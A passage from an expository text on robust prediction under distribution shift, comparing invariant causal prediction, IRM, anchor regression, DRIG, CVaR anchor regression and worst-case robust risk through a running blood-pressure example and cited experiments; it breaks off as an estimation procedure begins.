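| Average over 857 pairs | OLS | Causal regularisation |
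|---|---|---|
| Share of the five causes found | 64.7% | 63.7% |
| Share of non-causes correctly left out | 64.1% | 68.1% |
| Share of selected variables that are causes | 44.0% | 47.5% |

The gain is modest, and more than half of the selected variables are still not causes. The reported p-value for the second row is about 10⁻¹², which probably overstates the evidence because the 857 pairs reuse the same 53 environments. The sensor reading has no effects among the recorded variables, which makes the task easier for OLS than many real tasks.

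### Searching for an invariant set of inputs

Invariant causal prediction (ICP), which Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen proposed in 2016, addresses a different problem. The records contain the parents of the outcome, but the modeller does not know which inputs they are. ICP proceeds as follows:

1. Take a subset of the inputs and test whether the outcome has the same distribution, given those inputs, in every environment.
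2. Repeat this for every subset, including the empty one, and keep those that pass.
3. Return the inputs that appear in all of the remaining subsets.

If no intervention acts on the outcome directly, the set of true parents passes the test with high probability. When it does, ICP returns a subset of the parents, so its output rarely includes a false cause.

ICP often finds no causes. Suppose the inputs are again blood pressure and the urine test, without kidney disease, and the hospitals differ only in how their laboratories calibrate the test. The set {pressure} passes, but so does the empty set, because damage has the same distribution at every hospital. These two sets have no input in common, so ICP returns nothing. If diets differ as well, the empty set fails and ICP correctly returns pressure. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant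 Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* that ICP often returns the empty set when there are too few interventions.

Hidden confounding causes a different failure, in which no set of predictors passes the test even though pressure is a cause of damage. In the running example, patients with reading x have average damage 2x − a, which depends on the hospital, so {pressure} fails. The empty set also fails, because the average damage across all of a hospital's patients is a, which varies between hospitals.

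The search also takes a lot of computation. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, and 40 inputs have more than a trillion. Gu and colleagues studied a linear model with two environments whose covariances are known exactly. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether any non-empty set of inputs has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. This means that no algorithm can solve every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of inputs, unless the widely believed conjecture that P ≠ NP is false. The problem remains NP-hard even when the data identify the causal coefficients uniquely.

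More data would not remove this obstacle. Earlier methods estimate the coefficients about as precisely as ordinary regression does, but they take exponential time. Gu and colleagues also show that, if P ≠ NP, the estimation error of a fast algorithm can shrink arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. With only ten inputs, though, it is feasible to try every subset.

A proposed method for larger problems adds a penalty to the pooled squared loss. The penalty's weight on each coefficient depends on how much using that input could change the predictions between environments. One setting limits the computation, and a second moves the solution from pooled OLS to the causal coefficients. The method recovers the causal coefficients with little computation only if the relations among the variables have a suitably simple structure. A modeller may also prefer a solution that stops short of the causal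 coefficients. Suppose that 95% of cows in one set of photographs and 70% in another stand on grass, and that the same percentages of camels stand on sand. An invariant classifier ignores the background because its usefulness varies between the sets. That is wise if future photographs might reverse the pattern, but it wastes information if most cows will still be on grass.

### Invariant risk minimisation and its failures

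Testing subsets of inputs makes little sense for images, because a single pixel has no fixed meaning. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019 to extend the idea to neural networks. A network computes features Φ(X), and a final predictor w turns them into a forecast. IRM minimises the total training risk under the condition that the same w is the best final predictor in every environment. This condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version fixes w at 1 and penalises the squared derivative of each environment's risk with respect to w. The derivative is zero when rescaling the forecasts would not improve them in that environment.

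For a linear model in the running example, half of this derivative is

β · [(β − 2) + a²(β − 1)]

It is zero for slopes 0 and 2 at the unshifted hospital, and for slopes 0 and 1.5 at the shifted ones. Only slope 0 makes it zero at all three hospitals, so a strong penalty produces a model that ignores blood pressure. The causal slope fails the condition because, with a hidden confounder, it isn't the best predictor at any of the hospitals.

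IRM can also fail because it accepts too many solutions. For a linear model, each environment contributes one equation, so two environments and ten inputs leave an eight-dimensional surface of solutions. IRM selects the one with the lowest training risk, a criterion that doesn't favour the causal inputs. *Risk Variance Penalization* (Xie, Ye and colleagues, 2020) reports a 2020 proof by Rosenfeld and colleagues that IRM may fail catastrophically unless the test environments are sufficiently similar to the training environments. This is a serious objection, because the reason for using IRM was to protect a model in dissimilar environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath and colleagues, 2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the intended invariance even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments.

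An alternative is to make the risk itself equal across environments. Krueger and colleagues extended group DRO in 2020 by allowing negative weights. In the running example, a weight of −1 on the unshifted hospital and +1 on each shifted one gives

(β − 2)² + 1 + 2(β − 1)²

This is the risk at a hospital with E[A²] = 2, a stronger shift than any in the training data. Xie and colleagues show that the worst-case risk over such weights equals the average risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation of the risk across environments, and propose minimising that sum directly. In the running example, with a large multiple, the method finds slope 1, at which all hospitals have the same risk.

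Equal risks are a sign of causality only if the noise is the same everywhere. The last two columns of the next table show the earlier case where the unshifted hospital measures damage with an old device that adds noise with variance 3.

| Method | Slope | Risk at A = 3 | Slope with old device | Risk at A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled ERM | 1.6 | 4.40 | 1.6 | 4.40 |
| Instrumental variable | 1 | 2.00 | 1 | 2.00 |
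| IRM, strong penalty | 0 | 14.00 | 0 | 14.00 |
| Equal risks, strong penalty | 1 | 2.00 | 2.73 | 28.54 |

With the old device, the method can equalise the risks only by making the model worse at the shifted hospitals, and its slope ends up further from 1 than the OLS slope of 2. The device does not affect the instrumental-variable estimate, because its errors average zero.

### Learning from a single environment

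All these estimation methods need several environments or an instrument. In *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026) study what can be learned from a single environment. They assume that the noise in the outcome is independent of the causal prediction, so the causal predictor's average squared error is the same whether it predicts a high or a low value. A model that uses variables affected by the outcome often lacks this property.

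The method checks a candidate model by keeping only the cases whose predictions lie below a threshold and comparing their average squared error with the overall average. Each threshold creates a synthetic environment. The penalty sums the squared differences over all thresholds, giving less weight to thresholds that few cases fall below. A parameter λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In two simulations, one variable caused the outcome and another was a consequence of it. A linear model received the two variables as separate inputs, while a small neural network received only their sum and difference. The test data changed only how the consequence came about. The linear model had 2,000 training cases and a penalty of λ = 10⁶. The network also had 2,000, and λ = 5,000 gave it the best worst case. Mean squared errors were:

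| Test data | Linear, ERM | Linear, penalised | Network, ERM | Network, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 2.86 | 4.01 | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| Consequence reversed | 9.17 | 4.03 | 3.06 | 1.84 |
| Consequence noisier | 8.93 | 4.02 | 2.41 | 1.58 |
| Consequence strongly reversed | 13.86 | 4.01 | 5.01 | 2.30 |

The true causal function has an error of about 4.01 in the linear simulation and about 1 in the other. The linear model essentially recovers this function. The network improves on ERM under every shift, but its errors are still well above those of the causal function, and doubling λ to 10,000 increased all four of them.

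The linear simulation depended on its noise having two separate peaks. If inputs and outcome are jointly Gaussian, the OLS error is independent of the inputs, so OLS has zero penalty as well as the lowest risk. In the unshifted hospital, the method therefore returns slope 2 for every λ. The causal slope violates the criterion there, because its average squared error among patients with reading x is 1 + x². In general, the method finds the causal function only if no other predictor that meets the criterion has predictions correlated with the noise. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this condition cannot be confirmed from a single distribution.

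They also used the retinal cell data, testing on 50 new suppression experiments. When trained only on untreated cells, their method had a largest error in any experiment of 0.741, compared with 1.113 for OLS. With one suppression experiment added to the training data, its largest error was 0.731, compared with 0.993 for Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), which learns the directions of shifts from observed environments. With ten added, DRIG did better, at 0.688 compared with 0.729, and a combination of the two methods had the lowest error, at 0.677.

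These figures are optimistic, because Yang and colleagues tuned each method on the test experiments. With untreated cells alone, the best λ was always the largest they tried, and they have no rule for choosing it from the training data. They also chose the 50 test experiments where OLS trained on untreated cells did worst. This selection may explain much of the contrast with Berarducci and colleagues, who tested on 417 experiments and found OLS better in most of them when training data were plentiful.

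## Protection up to a chosen strength in observed directions

The causal slope of 1 withstands any diet shift, but a slope between 1 and 2 predicts better when shifts are moderate. In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) proposed a way to find such slopes using data from several environments. One parameter, γ, sets how strong a shift the model is protected against.

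### Weighting the average errors

The method needs an anchor, a variable that creates differences in the data and that none of the other variables influence. It can be the hospital, the date or the experimental batch, and only the training data have to include it. If the anchor is the hospital, anchor regression minimises

Σ_e w_e · σ_e²(β) + γ · Σ_e w_e · μ_e(β)²

Here w_e is the share of patients from hospital e and, as before, μ_e and σ_e² are the mean and variance of the errors there. If the anchor is numerical, such as altitude, the method regresses the errors on it and gives the predicted part the weight γ.

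Three values of γ give familiar methods:

- At γ = 0, only differences between patients of the same hospital count. This amounts to subtracting each hospital's averages from its data before fitting.
- At γ = 1, the sum is the ordinary mean squared error, so the method is OLS on the pooled data.
- As γ grows without limit, the average errors must come as close to zero as possible. The result is the instrumental-variable estimate, which equals β* if the hospital is a valid instrument.

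The computation needs only ordinary regression software. One multiplies every hospital's averages by √γ, leaves each patient's deviation from those averages unchanged, and runs OLS on the result. Take the two shifted hospitals, with equal numbers of patients. Their average readings and damage are (−1, −1) and (1, 1). At γ = 4, these move to (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and the fitted slope falls from 1.5 to 1.2. (The usual confidence intervals for OLS are not valid on the transformed data.)

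### Why the penalty equals a worst-case risk

Rothenhäusler and colleagues assume a linear structural causal model. Each input, outcome or hidden confounder is a linear function of the others, plus noise ε and a shift MA. The matrix M describes how strongly the anchor A moves each variable. In a new environment, another shift v replaces MA and everything else stays the same. They prove that, for every β, the anchor regression objective equals

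sup over v in C_γ of E_v[ (Y − βᵀX)² ]

where

C_γ = { v : vvᵀ ≼ γ · M E[AAᵀ] Mᵀ }

The symbol ≼ means that the matrix on the left is no larger than the one on the right in any direction, so (uᵀv)² ≤ γ · E[(uᵀMA)²] for every vector u. At γ = 4, the new shift can be up to twice the root-mean-square training shift in any direction. The allowed shifts form an ellipsoid whose shape comes from the training data and whose size comes from γ.

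The proof has four steps:

1. Because the model is linear, the error is Y − βᵀX = wᵀ(ε + v) for some vector w that depends on β.
2. The noise averages zero and is independent of the shift, so the risk is E[(wᵀε)²] + (wᵀv)².
3. By the definition of C_γ, the last term is at most γ · E[(wᵀMA)²], and some shift in the set reaches this maximum.
4. In the training data, the average error in an environment is wᵀMA, and the remaining error is wᵀε. The two terms are therefore the variance within environments and γ times the average of the squared mean errors.

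The modeller does not need to know w, M or the causal relations. Because the equation holds for every β, it also gives the robust risk of a linear model fitted by another method. The equation also covers random shifts, with E[vvᵀ] in place of vvᵀ.

### A robust risk that levels off

With the two shifted hospitals, E[A²] = 1 and the objective is

(β − 2)² + 1 + γ(β − 1)²

The best slope is 1 + 1/(1 + γ), and its robust risk is 2 − 1/(1 + γ).

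| γ | Strongest shift covered | Slope | Risk without a shift | Robust risk | Risk at A = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 (pooled OLS) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.64 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.1 | 1.81 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Infinity | Any | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the unshifted hospital would lower E[A²] to 2/3. Varying γ would still produce the same slopes, but each would occur at a γ 1.5 times as large. This is why pooled OLS on all three hospitals gave a slope of 1.6 instead of 1.5.

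The robust risk levels off because slope 1 has a risk of 2 under any diet shift, so the smallest robust risk can never exceed 2. As γ grows, the best slope approaches 1 so quickly that the contribution of the shift, γ(β − 1)², eventually shrinks, from 0.25 at γ = 1 to 0.09 at γ = 9. The remaining risk comes almost entirely from giving up the information in the readings about kidney disease. The Wasserstein ball's robust risk also levelled off, but at 5, where the model no longer used blood pressure.

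A finite γ can help even if it does not match the shift exactly. In this example, anchor regression has a lower risk than the causal slope of 1 whenever E[A²] is below 2γ + 1. The slope for γ = 4 is designed for shifts up to 2, but its risk stays below the causal slope's until the shift reaches 3, and keeps growing after that.

If all the variables are jointly Gaussian, the objective also equals a quantile of the risk across environments. At γ = 3.84, for example, it equals the 95th percentile. This interpretation does not require a causal model.

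### When the anchor affects the outcome directly

The theorem allows the anchor to affect the outcome or the hidden confounder directly, even though such an effect would make it an invalid instrument. Suppose again that treatment follows diet and lowers damage by a/2. The penalty becomes γ(β − ½)², and the slope approaches 0.5 instead of 1 as γ grows.

At γ = 9, the slope is 0.65 and its robust risk is 3.03. By comparison, the causal slope has a risk of 4.25 at a hospital with A = 3 and the usual treatment. Without the treatment, slope 0.65 has a risk of 3.93 at that hospital, and the causal slope again does better.

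If the hospitals differed only in how common kidney disease is, the penalty would be proportional to (β − 2)², and every γ would give slope 2, which protects against such shifts. In a similar simulation by Rothenhäusler and colleagues, both OLS and anchor regression with γ = 5 had lower risk than the causal coefficient, however strongly the confounder shifted.

Slopes can agree at every γ even when there is confounding. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that if γ = 0 and the limit of large γ give the same coefficients, then so does every γ in between. These coefficients are causal effects under further conditions, including that an anchor shifts each input directly. The kidney example does not meet that condition, so the slope is 2 at every γ even though the causal coefficient is 1. Berarducci and colleagues also give an example with two environments where anchor regression does not approach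 the causal coefficients as γ grows.

### A test on bicycle rentals

Rothenhäusler and colleagues tested the method on 17,379 hourly counts of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from 2011 and 2012. The inputs were temperature, perceived temperature, humidity and wind speed, and the anchor was the day. They divided the period into five consecutive blocks and tested on each block after training on the other four.

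Larger values of γ reduced the error on the worst days and slightly increased it on the best ones, as the theory predicts. A γ of about 2 gave the lowest 90th percentile of daily error, 10% below that of OLS. This γ was chosen on the test blocks, so the 10% is somewhat optimistic. The best γ was also far from infinity, which is evidence against using the instrumental-variable limit (γ → ∞) by default for prediction.

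### Staying close to OLS when the instrument is weak

Anchor regression has the same algebraic form as the k-class estimators, which econometricians have used since the 1950s to estimate causal effects. Jakobsen and Peters (2020) use this connection in *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* to prove that k-class estimators are optimal for prediction under bounded interventions.

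Jakobsen and Peters also propose PULSE, the "p-uncorrelated least squares estimator". It picks the point with the smallest mean squared prediction error within a confidence region for the causal coefficient. If the hospitals hardly differ, the region is wide and the estimate can stay close to OLS instead of following a very noisy instrumental-variable estimate. They report less variability in their simulations, and better performance than other estimators in several settings with weak instruments.

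PULSE is still a method for estimating β*. How far it moves from OLS depends on the amount of data, not on the shifts the modeller expects. With enough data it converges to the causal coefficient, and there is no longer a compromise between performance in ordinary hospitals and in shifted ones.

### Using differences in spread as well as averages

Anchor regression can strengthen its protection only in directions where averages differ. Suppose one hospital is unshifted and, at another, salt intake varies from patient to patient, with mean zero and variance 1. Both hospitals then have the same averages, so the penalty is zero and anchor regression returns the pooled OLS slope of 1.67 for every γ.

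Distributional Robustness via Invariant Gradients (DRIG), which Shen, Bühlmann and Taeb (2023), in *Causality-oriented robustness*, introduced, compares whole risks instead of average errors. It minimises

R₀(β) + γ · Σ_e w_e · [ R_e(β) − R₀(β) ]

where R₀ is the risk in a reference environment with the weakest shifts. At γ = 0 this is OLS on the reference environment, and at γ = 1 it is pooled OLS. With two environments, the limit of large γ is the causal Dantzig. The method's name refers to this limit, in which the average loss across the environments and the loss in the reference environment have the same gradient.

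With equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, the objective is

(β − 2)² + 1 + (γ/2)(β − 1)²

The slope is 1.67 at γ = 1 and 1.33 at γ = 4, and approaches 1 as γ grows.

Let S_e be the second-moment matrix of the noise and shift together in environment e. Shen and colleagues prove that DRIG minimises the worst-case risk over all noise v with

E[vvᵀ] ≼ S₀ + γ · Σ_e w_e · (S_e − S₀)

If the environments differ only in their averages, DRIG and anchor regression coincide. Otherwise DRIG can protect in many more directions. With two environments, for example, anchor regression can extend its protection only within a space of at most two dimensions, however many inputs there are. DRIG covers every direction if the second environment adds variation to all the variables.

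DRIG needs a reference environment whose second moments are the smallest in every direction, although Shen and colleagues show that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. This requirement makes DRIG more sensitive than anchor regression to differences in noise. If the old measuring device is at a shifted hospital, it only adds a constant to the objective, so the estimate does not change. If it is at the unshifted hospital, no hospital satisfies the condition. With all three original hospitals and γ = 4, DRIG then returns a slope of 2.5, further from 1 than the OLS slope of 2. Anchor regression returns 1.27 with or without the device, because the device does not change any averages.

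### How DRIG did on cells and patients

Using the retinal cell data from the previous section, Shen and colleagues trained on the untreated cells and ten suppression experiments, then tested on 50 experiments that suppressed other genes. DRIG's largest error fell as γ grew and changed little once γ exceeded about 5. Anchor regression's largest error also fell but generally stayed higher, which suggests that the experiments changed the spread of gene activity as well as its average. Group DRO did worse than both.

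The 50 test experiments were those where OLS did worst, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so the size of the improvement over OLS means little. The comparison between DRIG and anchor regression seems fairer.

The other test was to predict the average heart rate of intensive-care patients from 31 inputs. The training data came from 784 patients in four US regions, and the test data came from 67 patients at a Boston hospital. DRIG had lower error than pooled OLS, even though these data do not satisfy the condition on the reference environment. Anchor regression and group DRO did not improve on pooled OLS. But 67 patients from one hospital are too few to show that DRIG's advantage would hold elsewhere.

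### Nonlinear models through learned representations

These guarantees require linear relations between the inputs and the outcome. Sola, Bühlmann and Shen (2025), in *Causality-Inspired Robustness for Nonlinear Models via Representation Learning*, relax this by assuming that the relations become linear after some unknown transformation of the inputs. Their method, CIRRL, has two steps:

1. Train an autoencoder, a network that compresses the inputs into a few numbers and reconstructs them. An extra term in the loss encourages these numbers to have a Gaussian distribution within each environment.
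2. Run DRIG with the compressed numbers as inputs.

The autoencoder only needs to recover an affine version of the true variables, which may mix, rescale and shift them as long as no information is lost, because a linear regression on that version can make the same predictions. Sola and colleagues prove that the final predictor then has the smallest robust risk of any function with a finite mean square, including nonlinear ones. The proof also requires that the noise and shifts have elliptical distributions, such as the Gaussian, and that the average shift affects the outcome only through the transformed inputs.

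In a simulation, Sola and colleagues generated two hidden variables, turned them into ten inputs with a polynomial, and drew 2,000 cases from each of five environments. CIRRL predicted better under new shifts than neural networks trained with ERM or IRM, even when the test data violated the assumption of elliptical distributions. IRM did worse than ERM, and they suggest this may be because the shifts were finite.

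On the retinal cell data, CIRRL generally had lower errors than the same two competitors, and its performance levelled off once γ exceeded about 10. Sola and colleagues did not compare it with linear DRIG, so it is unclear whether the nonlinear step helped. They also had no clear way to choose the number of compressed variables on the real data. The assumption that the autoencoder recovers the right variables up to an affine transformation is plausible in a simulation designed around it, but would be hard to check on real inputs.

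### Rare shifts and CVaR anchor regression

Anchor regression averages the squares of the training shifts before scaling them, so a shift that occurs in few environments adds little to the ellipsoid. Suppose one hospital in 50 has a large shift in a direction where the other 49 have none. The mean squared shift in that direction is 1/50 of the large shift squared, so γ must be 50 to cover the large shift, even though it is already in the training data. This also stretches the ellipsoid by a factor of about seven in every other direction, which reduces accuracy at ordinary hospitals to protect against shifts that nobody expects.

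Londschien proposes to change the penalty. CVaR anchor regression minimises

Σ_e w_e · σ_e²(β) + γ · CVaR_α( μ_e(β)² )

The last term averages the squared mean errors over the worst fraction α of environments. At α = 1, the method is ordinary anchor regression.

Londschien's main example has two inputs, each with a causal coefficient of zero. In 90% of the training data, the shift is 1 in either direction along the first input. In the other 10%, it is 3 in either direction along the second input. The mean squared shift is 0.9 · 1² = 0.9 along the first input and 0.1 · 3² = 0.9 along the second, so anchor regression treats both directions alike, and the set of shifts it protects against is a circle. For the circle to contain a shift of 3 along the second input, 0.9γ must be at least 9, so γ must be at least 10. The circle then also contains shifts of 3 along the first input.

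CVaR anchor regression with α = 0.1 allows any reweighting of the environments that gives none of them more than ten times its original weight. Each reweighting has its own ellipse of shifts, and the protected set is the union of all these ellipses. If the rare environments get a total weight of t, the ellipse at γ = 1 is

x₁²/(1 − t) + x₂²/(9t) ≤ 1

As t varies from 0 to 1, the ellipses fill a diamond with corners at ±1 on the first axis and ±3 on the second. The diamond contains all the training shifts, and γ does not have to exceed 1.

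One can calculate the risks from the model. In this example, the common environments also have noisier outcomes, so their risk is higher in most rows.

| Method | Coefficients | Risk, common environments | Risk, rare environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor regression, γ = 1 (pooled OLS) | 0.34 and 0.34 | 3.22 | 3.17 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 10 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 3.68 | 2.74 |
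| CVaR anchor regression, γ = 1, α = 0.1 | 0.41 and 0.14 | 3.45 | 2.45 |
| Causal coefficients | 0 and 0 | 4.00 | 3.00 |

Anchor regression has its lowest risk in the rare environments at γ = 5, but CVaR anchor regression has a lower risk than that setting in both kinds of environment. CVaR anchor regression can keep a large coefficient for the first input, whose shifts are small, and reduce only the coefficient for the second.

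More generally, if α is no larger than the share of the rarest environment, the protected set is the convex hull of the training shifts and their negatives (the smallest convex set that contains them all), scaled by √γ.

The new penalty makes no difference in the blood pressure example, because there is only one direction and changing α has the same effect as changing γ. The same is true with several inputs if the shifts have an elliptical distribution. In those cases the method only makes the estimates noisier, because they depend on fewer environments. In Londschien's three simulated examples, smaller values of α lowered both the median and the 90th percentile of the risk with at least 1,000 training cases. With fewer cases, smaller values could raise the risk in one example.

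The guarantee also assumes that the noise in the new environment matches the average noise in training. It therefore does not limit the risk at a hospital with unusually noisy outcomes, even if that hospital's shift is covered. This limitation arises because the method gives noisy environments no extra weight.

### New York taxi fares

Londschien tested the method by predicting the logarithm of the total charge for a taxi trip from its distance, duration, time of day and a few other inputs. The training data were about six million trips from July 2019. The anchor was the pickup zone, which gave 261 environments. The test data were 202,790 trips from April 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic.

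Lowering α and γ together reduced the average risk in the worst tenth of zones, while the mean risk over all zones stayed about the same. This held for linear models, boosted trees and neural networks, although the theorem covers only linear models. Londschien matched the models by their mean risk on the April trips, which a modeller in July 2019 could not have done. So the results show that good combinations of α and γ exist, but they don't show that one could have found them from the training data.

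### The limit that these methods share

Anchor regression, DRIG and CVaR anchor regression all build their sets by scaling differences between training environments, so γ has nothing to scale in directions where the environments do not differ. Suppose the records also contain cholesterol, and its distribution is the same at every hospital and unrelated to diet. The penalty then does not depend on the coefficient for cholesterol. If a fattier diet raises everyone's cholesterol at a new hospital, the risk can grow without limit as the shift grows, whatever value of γ the modeller chose. CIRRL has the same limitation, except that the directions are those of the learned variables.

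A modeller can add anchors to cover more directions, but only if the training data contain the corresponding differences. Rothenhäusler and colleagues warn that adding anchors for shifts that will not occur makes the model too cautious. Kostin and colleagues show that the additional shifts DRIG covers all lie within the directions in which the training environments differ. If the new environment also shifts in other directions, DRIG remains optimal only if those unseen shifts are vanishingly small.

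## Shifts in directions that training never showed

Anchor regression and DRIG cannot protect a model against a fattier diet if cholesterol never shifted in training, because the data do not show how raising cholesterol would affect organ damage. More patients from the same hospitals would not help. The modeller can still work out which causal models fit the data and choose the predictor with the smallest worst-case error across them.

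Kostin and colleagues developed this approach and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. The "worst-case robust risk" in the 2025 revision is the same quantity as the "identifiable robust risk" in the conference abstract.

### Several causal models for the same data

Let X₁ be blood pressure and X₂ cholesterol, with

X₁ = A₁ + η₁

X₂ = A₂ + η₂

Y = X₁ + αX₂ + ξ

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are independent of each other and have variance 1. As before, the covariance of η₁ and ξ is 1, and the three training hospitals have pressure shifts A₁ of −1, 0 and 1. None of them has a cholesterol shift, so A₂ = 0. The unknown α is the causal effect of cholesterol on damage. All three of the following models fit the data:

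| Effect α | Cov(η₂, ξ) | Var ξ | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | Cholesterol damages organs |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | Cholesterol has no effect but tends to accompany a hidden cause of damage |
| −1 | 2 | 6 | Cholesterol protects organs but accompanies a stronger hidden cause |

The data cannot distinguish these models. The average product of cholesterol and damage is α · Var η₂ + Cov(η₂, ξ), which equals 1 in every row and at every hospital. The other averages, variances and covariances are also the same across the models, so with Gaussian noise the models produce identical distributions. Kostin and colleagues call such models observationally equivalent. Infinitely many other values of α fit equally well.

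Pressure did shift, so comparing the hospitals' averages still gives it a coefficient of 1, as with one input. In general, the training data identify the causal coefficients only along directions in which the inputs shifted. If the inputs did not shift in every direction, the causal coefficient vector β* is partially identified, meaning that the data narrow it down to a set of possibilities.

Now let the new hospital's shifts satisfy E[A₁²] ≤ 4 and E[A₂²] ≤ γ', with the two shifts uncorrelated. A model with slopes β₁ and β₂ has robust risk

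(β₁ − 2)² + (β₂ − 1)² + 1 + 4(β₁ − 1)² + γ'(β₂ − α)²

With γ' = 4, the robust risks of two predictors are:

| Slopes on pressure and cholesterol | If α = 1 | If α = 0 | If α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1 | 1.8 | 5.8 | 17.8 |
| 1.2 and 0 | 6.8 | 2.8 | 6.8 |

Neither predictor is better in every column, and no amount of training data can determine which column applies. The robust risk is therefore only partially identified.

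If γ' = 0, the term containing α disappears and all the models imply the same robust risk. This is why anchor regression can find the robust predictor for shifts in observed directions even when β* is unknown. The problem also disappears when the training shifts cover every direction, because β* is then fully identified.

### The worst-case robust risk

Kostin and colleagues define the worst-case robust risk as the largest robust risk over all models that fit the training distributions. It involves two maxima, one over the shifts that may occur and one over the causal models that may be true:

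R_wc(β) = sup over θ in Θ_eq of R_rob(β; θ)

Here θ contains the causal coefficients and the noise covariances, and Θ_eq is the set of observationally equivalent models.

Without a further assumption, this quantity is infinite for every predictor as soon as γ' is above zero, since α could be anything. Kostin and colleagues therefore assume that the vector of causal coefficients has length at most C. They split it into a part β^S in the seen directions, which training identifies, and a part in the unseen directions. The unseen part can be no longer than

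C_ker = √(C² − ‖β^S‖²)

They also split the bound on future shifts into γ · M_seen for the seen directions and γ' · RRᵀ for the unseen ones. The columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1 that never shifted in training but may shift in use. The worst-case robust risk is then

R_wc(β) = R₀(β) + γ(β^S − β)ᵀM_seen(β^S − β) + γ'(C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)²

Kostin and colleagues name the three terms in their slides:

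1. The reference risk R₀ is the ordinary risk in the unshifted environment. It favours the OLS coefficients.
2. The invariance term penalises departures from the causal coefficients in the seen directions. Together with the reference risk, it gives the robust risk that anchor regression minimises.
3. The non-identifiability term penalises any use of the unseen directions, and stays positive even for a predictor that doesn't use them.

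The example explains the third term. The risk contains γ'(β₂ − α)², where α may lie anywhere between −C_ker and C_ker. If β₂ is positive, the worst value is α = −C_ker, which gives γ'(C_ker + β₂)². In this worst case, cholesterol has the strongest allowed effect, with the opposite sign to its coefficient in the predictor.

### How the best model changes with γ'

In the example, β^S = (1, 0). Setting C = √2 makes C_ker = 1, and the worst-case robust risk becomes

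(β₁ − 2)² + (β₂ − 1)² + 1 + 4(β₁ − 1)² + γ'(1 + |β₂|)²

The best predictor has a slope of 1.2 on pressure for every γ'. Its slope on cholesterol is (1 − γ')/(1 + γ') until γ' reaches 1, and zero from then on. The next table compares this predictor with anchor regression, set for the same pressure shifts, and with pooled OLS on the three hospitals. Anchor regression has slopes of 1.2 on pressure and 1 on cholesterol, and pooled OLS has slopes of 1.6 and 1.

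| γ' | Best slope on cholesterol | Worst-case robust risk, best predictor | Anchor regression | Pooled OLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 18.6 |

The figures for the best predictor are minimax values, meaning that no other way of turning these training distributions into a linear predictor has a lower worst-case robust risk. Kostin and colleagues show that, for large γ', the minimax value is γ' · C_ker² plus a term that does not depend on γ'. In the example, it is γ' + 2.8 when γ' is at least 1.

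So protection against unseen shifts is fundamentally more limited than protection against seen ones. The robust risk levels off as a seen shift grows, but it keeps growing with an unseen shift, because even a predictor that ignores cholesterol makes errors if cholesterol affects damage.

Methods still differ in how fast their risk grows. For anchor regression, the rate is (C_ker + ‖Rᵀβ‖)² per unit of γ', where β is the anchor regression predictor. In the example, this rate is 4, compared with 1 for a predictor that ignores cholesterol. Pooled OLS also has a rate of 4, so anchor regression keeps its advantage of 0.8 over pooled OLS, but this advantage becomes smaller relative to the two risks as they grow.

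The theorem also gives a threshold above which the best predictor certainly ignores the unseen directions:

γ'_th = (κ + 1) · ‖RRᵀΣ^S_ηξ‖ / C_ker

Here κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' noise covariance, and Σ^S_ηξ is the covariance between the inputs' noise and the outcome's noise in the model with coefficients β^S. In the example, κ = 1 and this covariance is (1, 1), so the threshold is 2. The slope already reaches zero at γ' = 1, so the threshold is sufficient but not exact. Below the threshold, the theorem gives only a lower bound on the minimax value. At γ' = 0.25 this bound is 2.05, while the true value is 2.6.

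### Abstaining in a direction

Kostin and colleagues say that such a predictor "abstains" in the unseen directions. It still makes a forecast for every patient, but the forecast does not change when the inputs move in those directions.

A direction can combine several inputs. If the training hospitals' diets always raised pressure and cholesterol by equal amounts, the unseen direction would be a rise in one and a fall in the other. A predictor abstains in that direction by giving both inputs the same slope, so it can still use both. It can also keep using an input that never shifted in training if the modeller is confident that the input won't shift in use.

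Protecting a model against shifts seen in training can make it more exposed to unseen ones. If η₁ and η₂ had a correlation of 0.5 and the other identified quantities stayed the same, the slope on cholesterol would be 0.82 for pooled OLS and 0.95 for anchor regression. Anchor regression relies less on pressure as a sign of hidden disease, so it relies more on cholesterol, which carries some of the same information. Its worst-case robust risk would grow by 3.8 per unit of γ', compared with 3.3 for pooled OLS.

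Abstaining can also increase the risk. If cholesterol damages organs with α = 1, the predictor that ignores it has a robust risk of 6.8 at γ' = 4, while anchor regression has 1.8. The case for abstaining depends on α = −1 being plausible. A cardiologist might be certain that cholesterol does not protect organs, which would restrict α to values between 0 and 1. The best slope at γ' = 4 would then be 0.5, with a worst-case robust risk of 3.05. Knowing the sign of the effect more than halves the risk here, but a bound on the length of the coefficient vector cannot rule out either sign.

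### Estimating the predictor

Kostin and colleagues also explain how to compute the predictor from samples. The modeller supplies data from several environments, the strengths γ and γ', the directions of future shifts and the bound C. The method then proceeds as follows:

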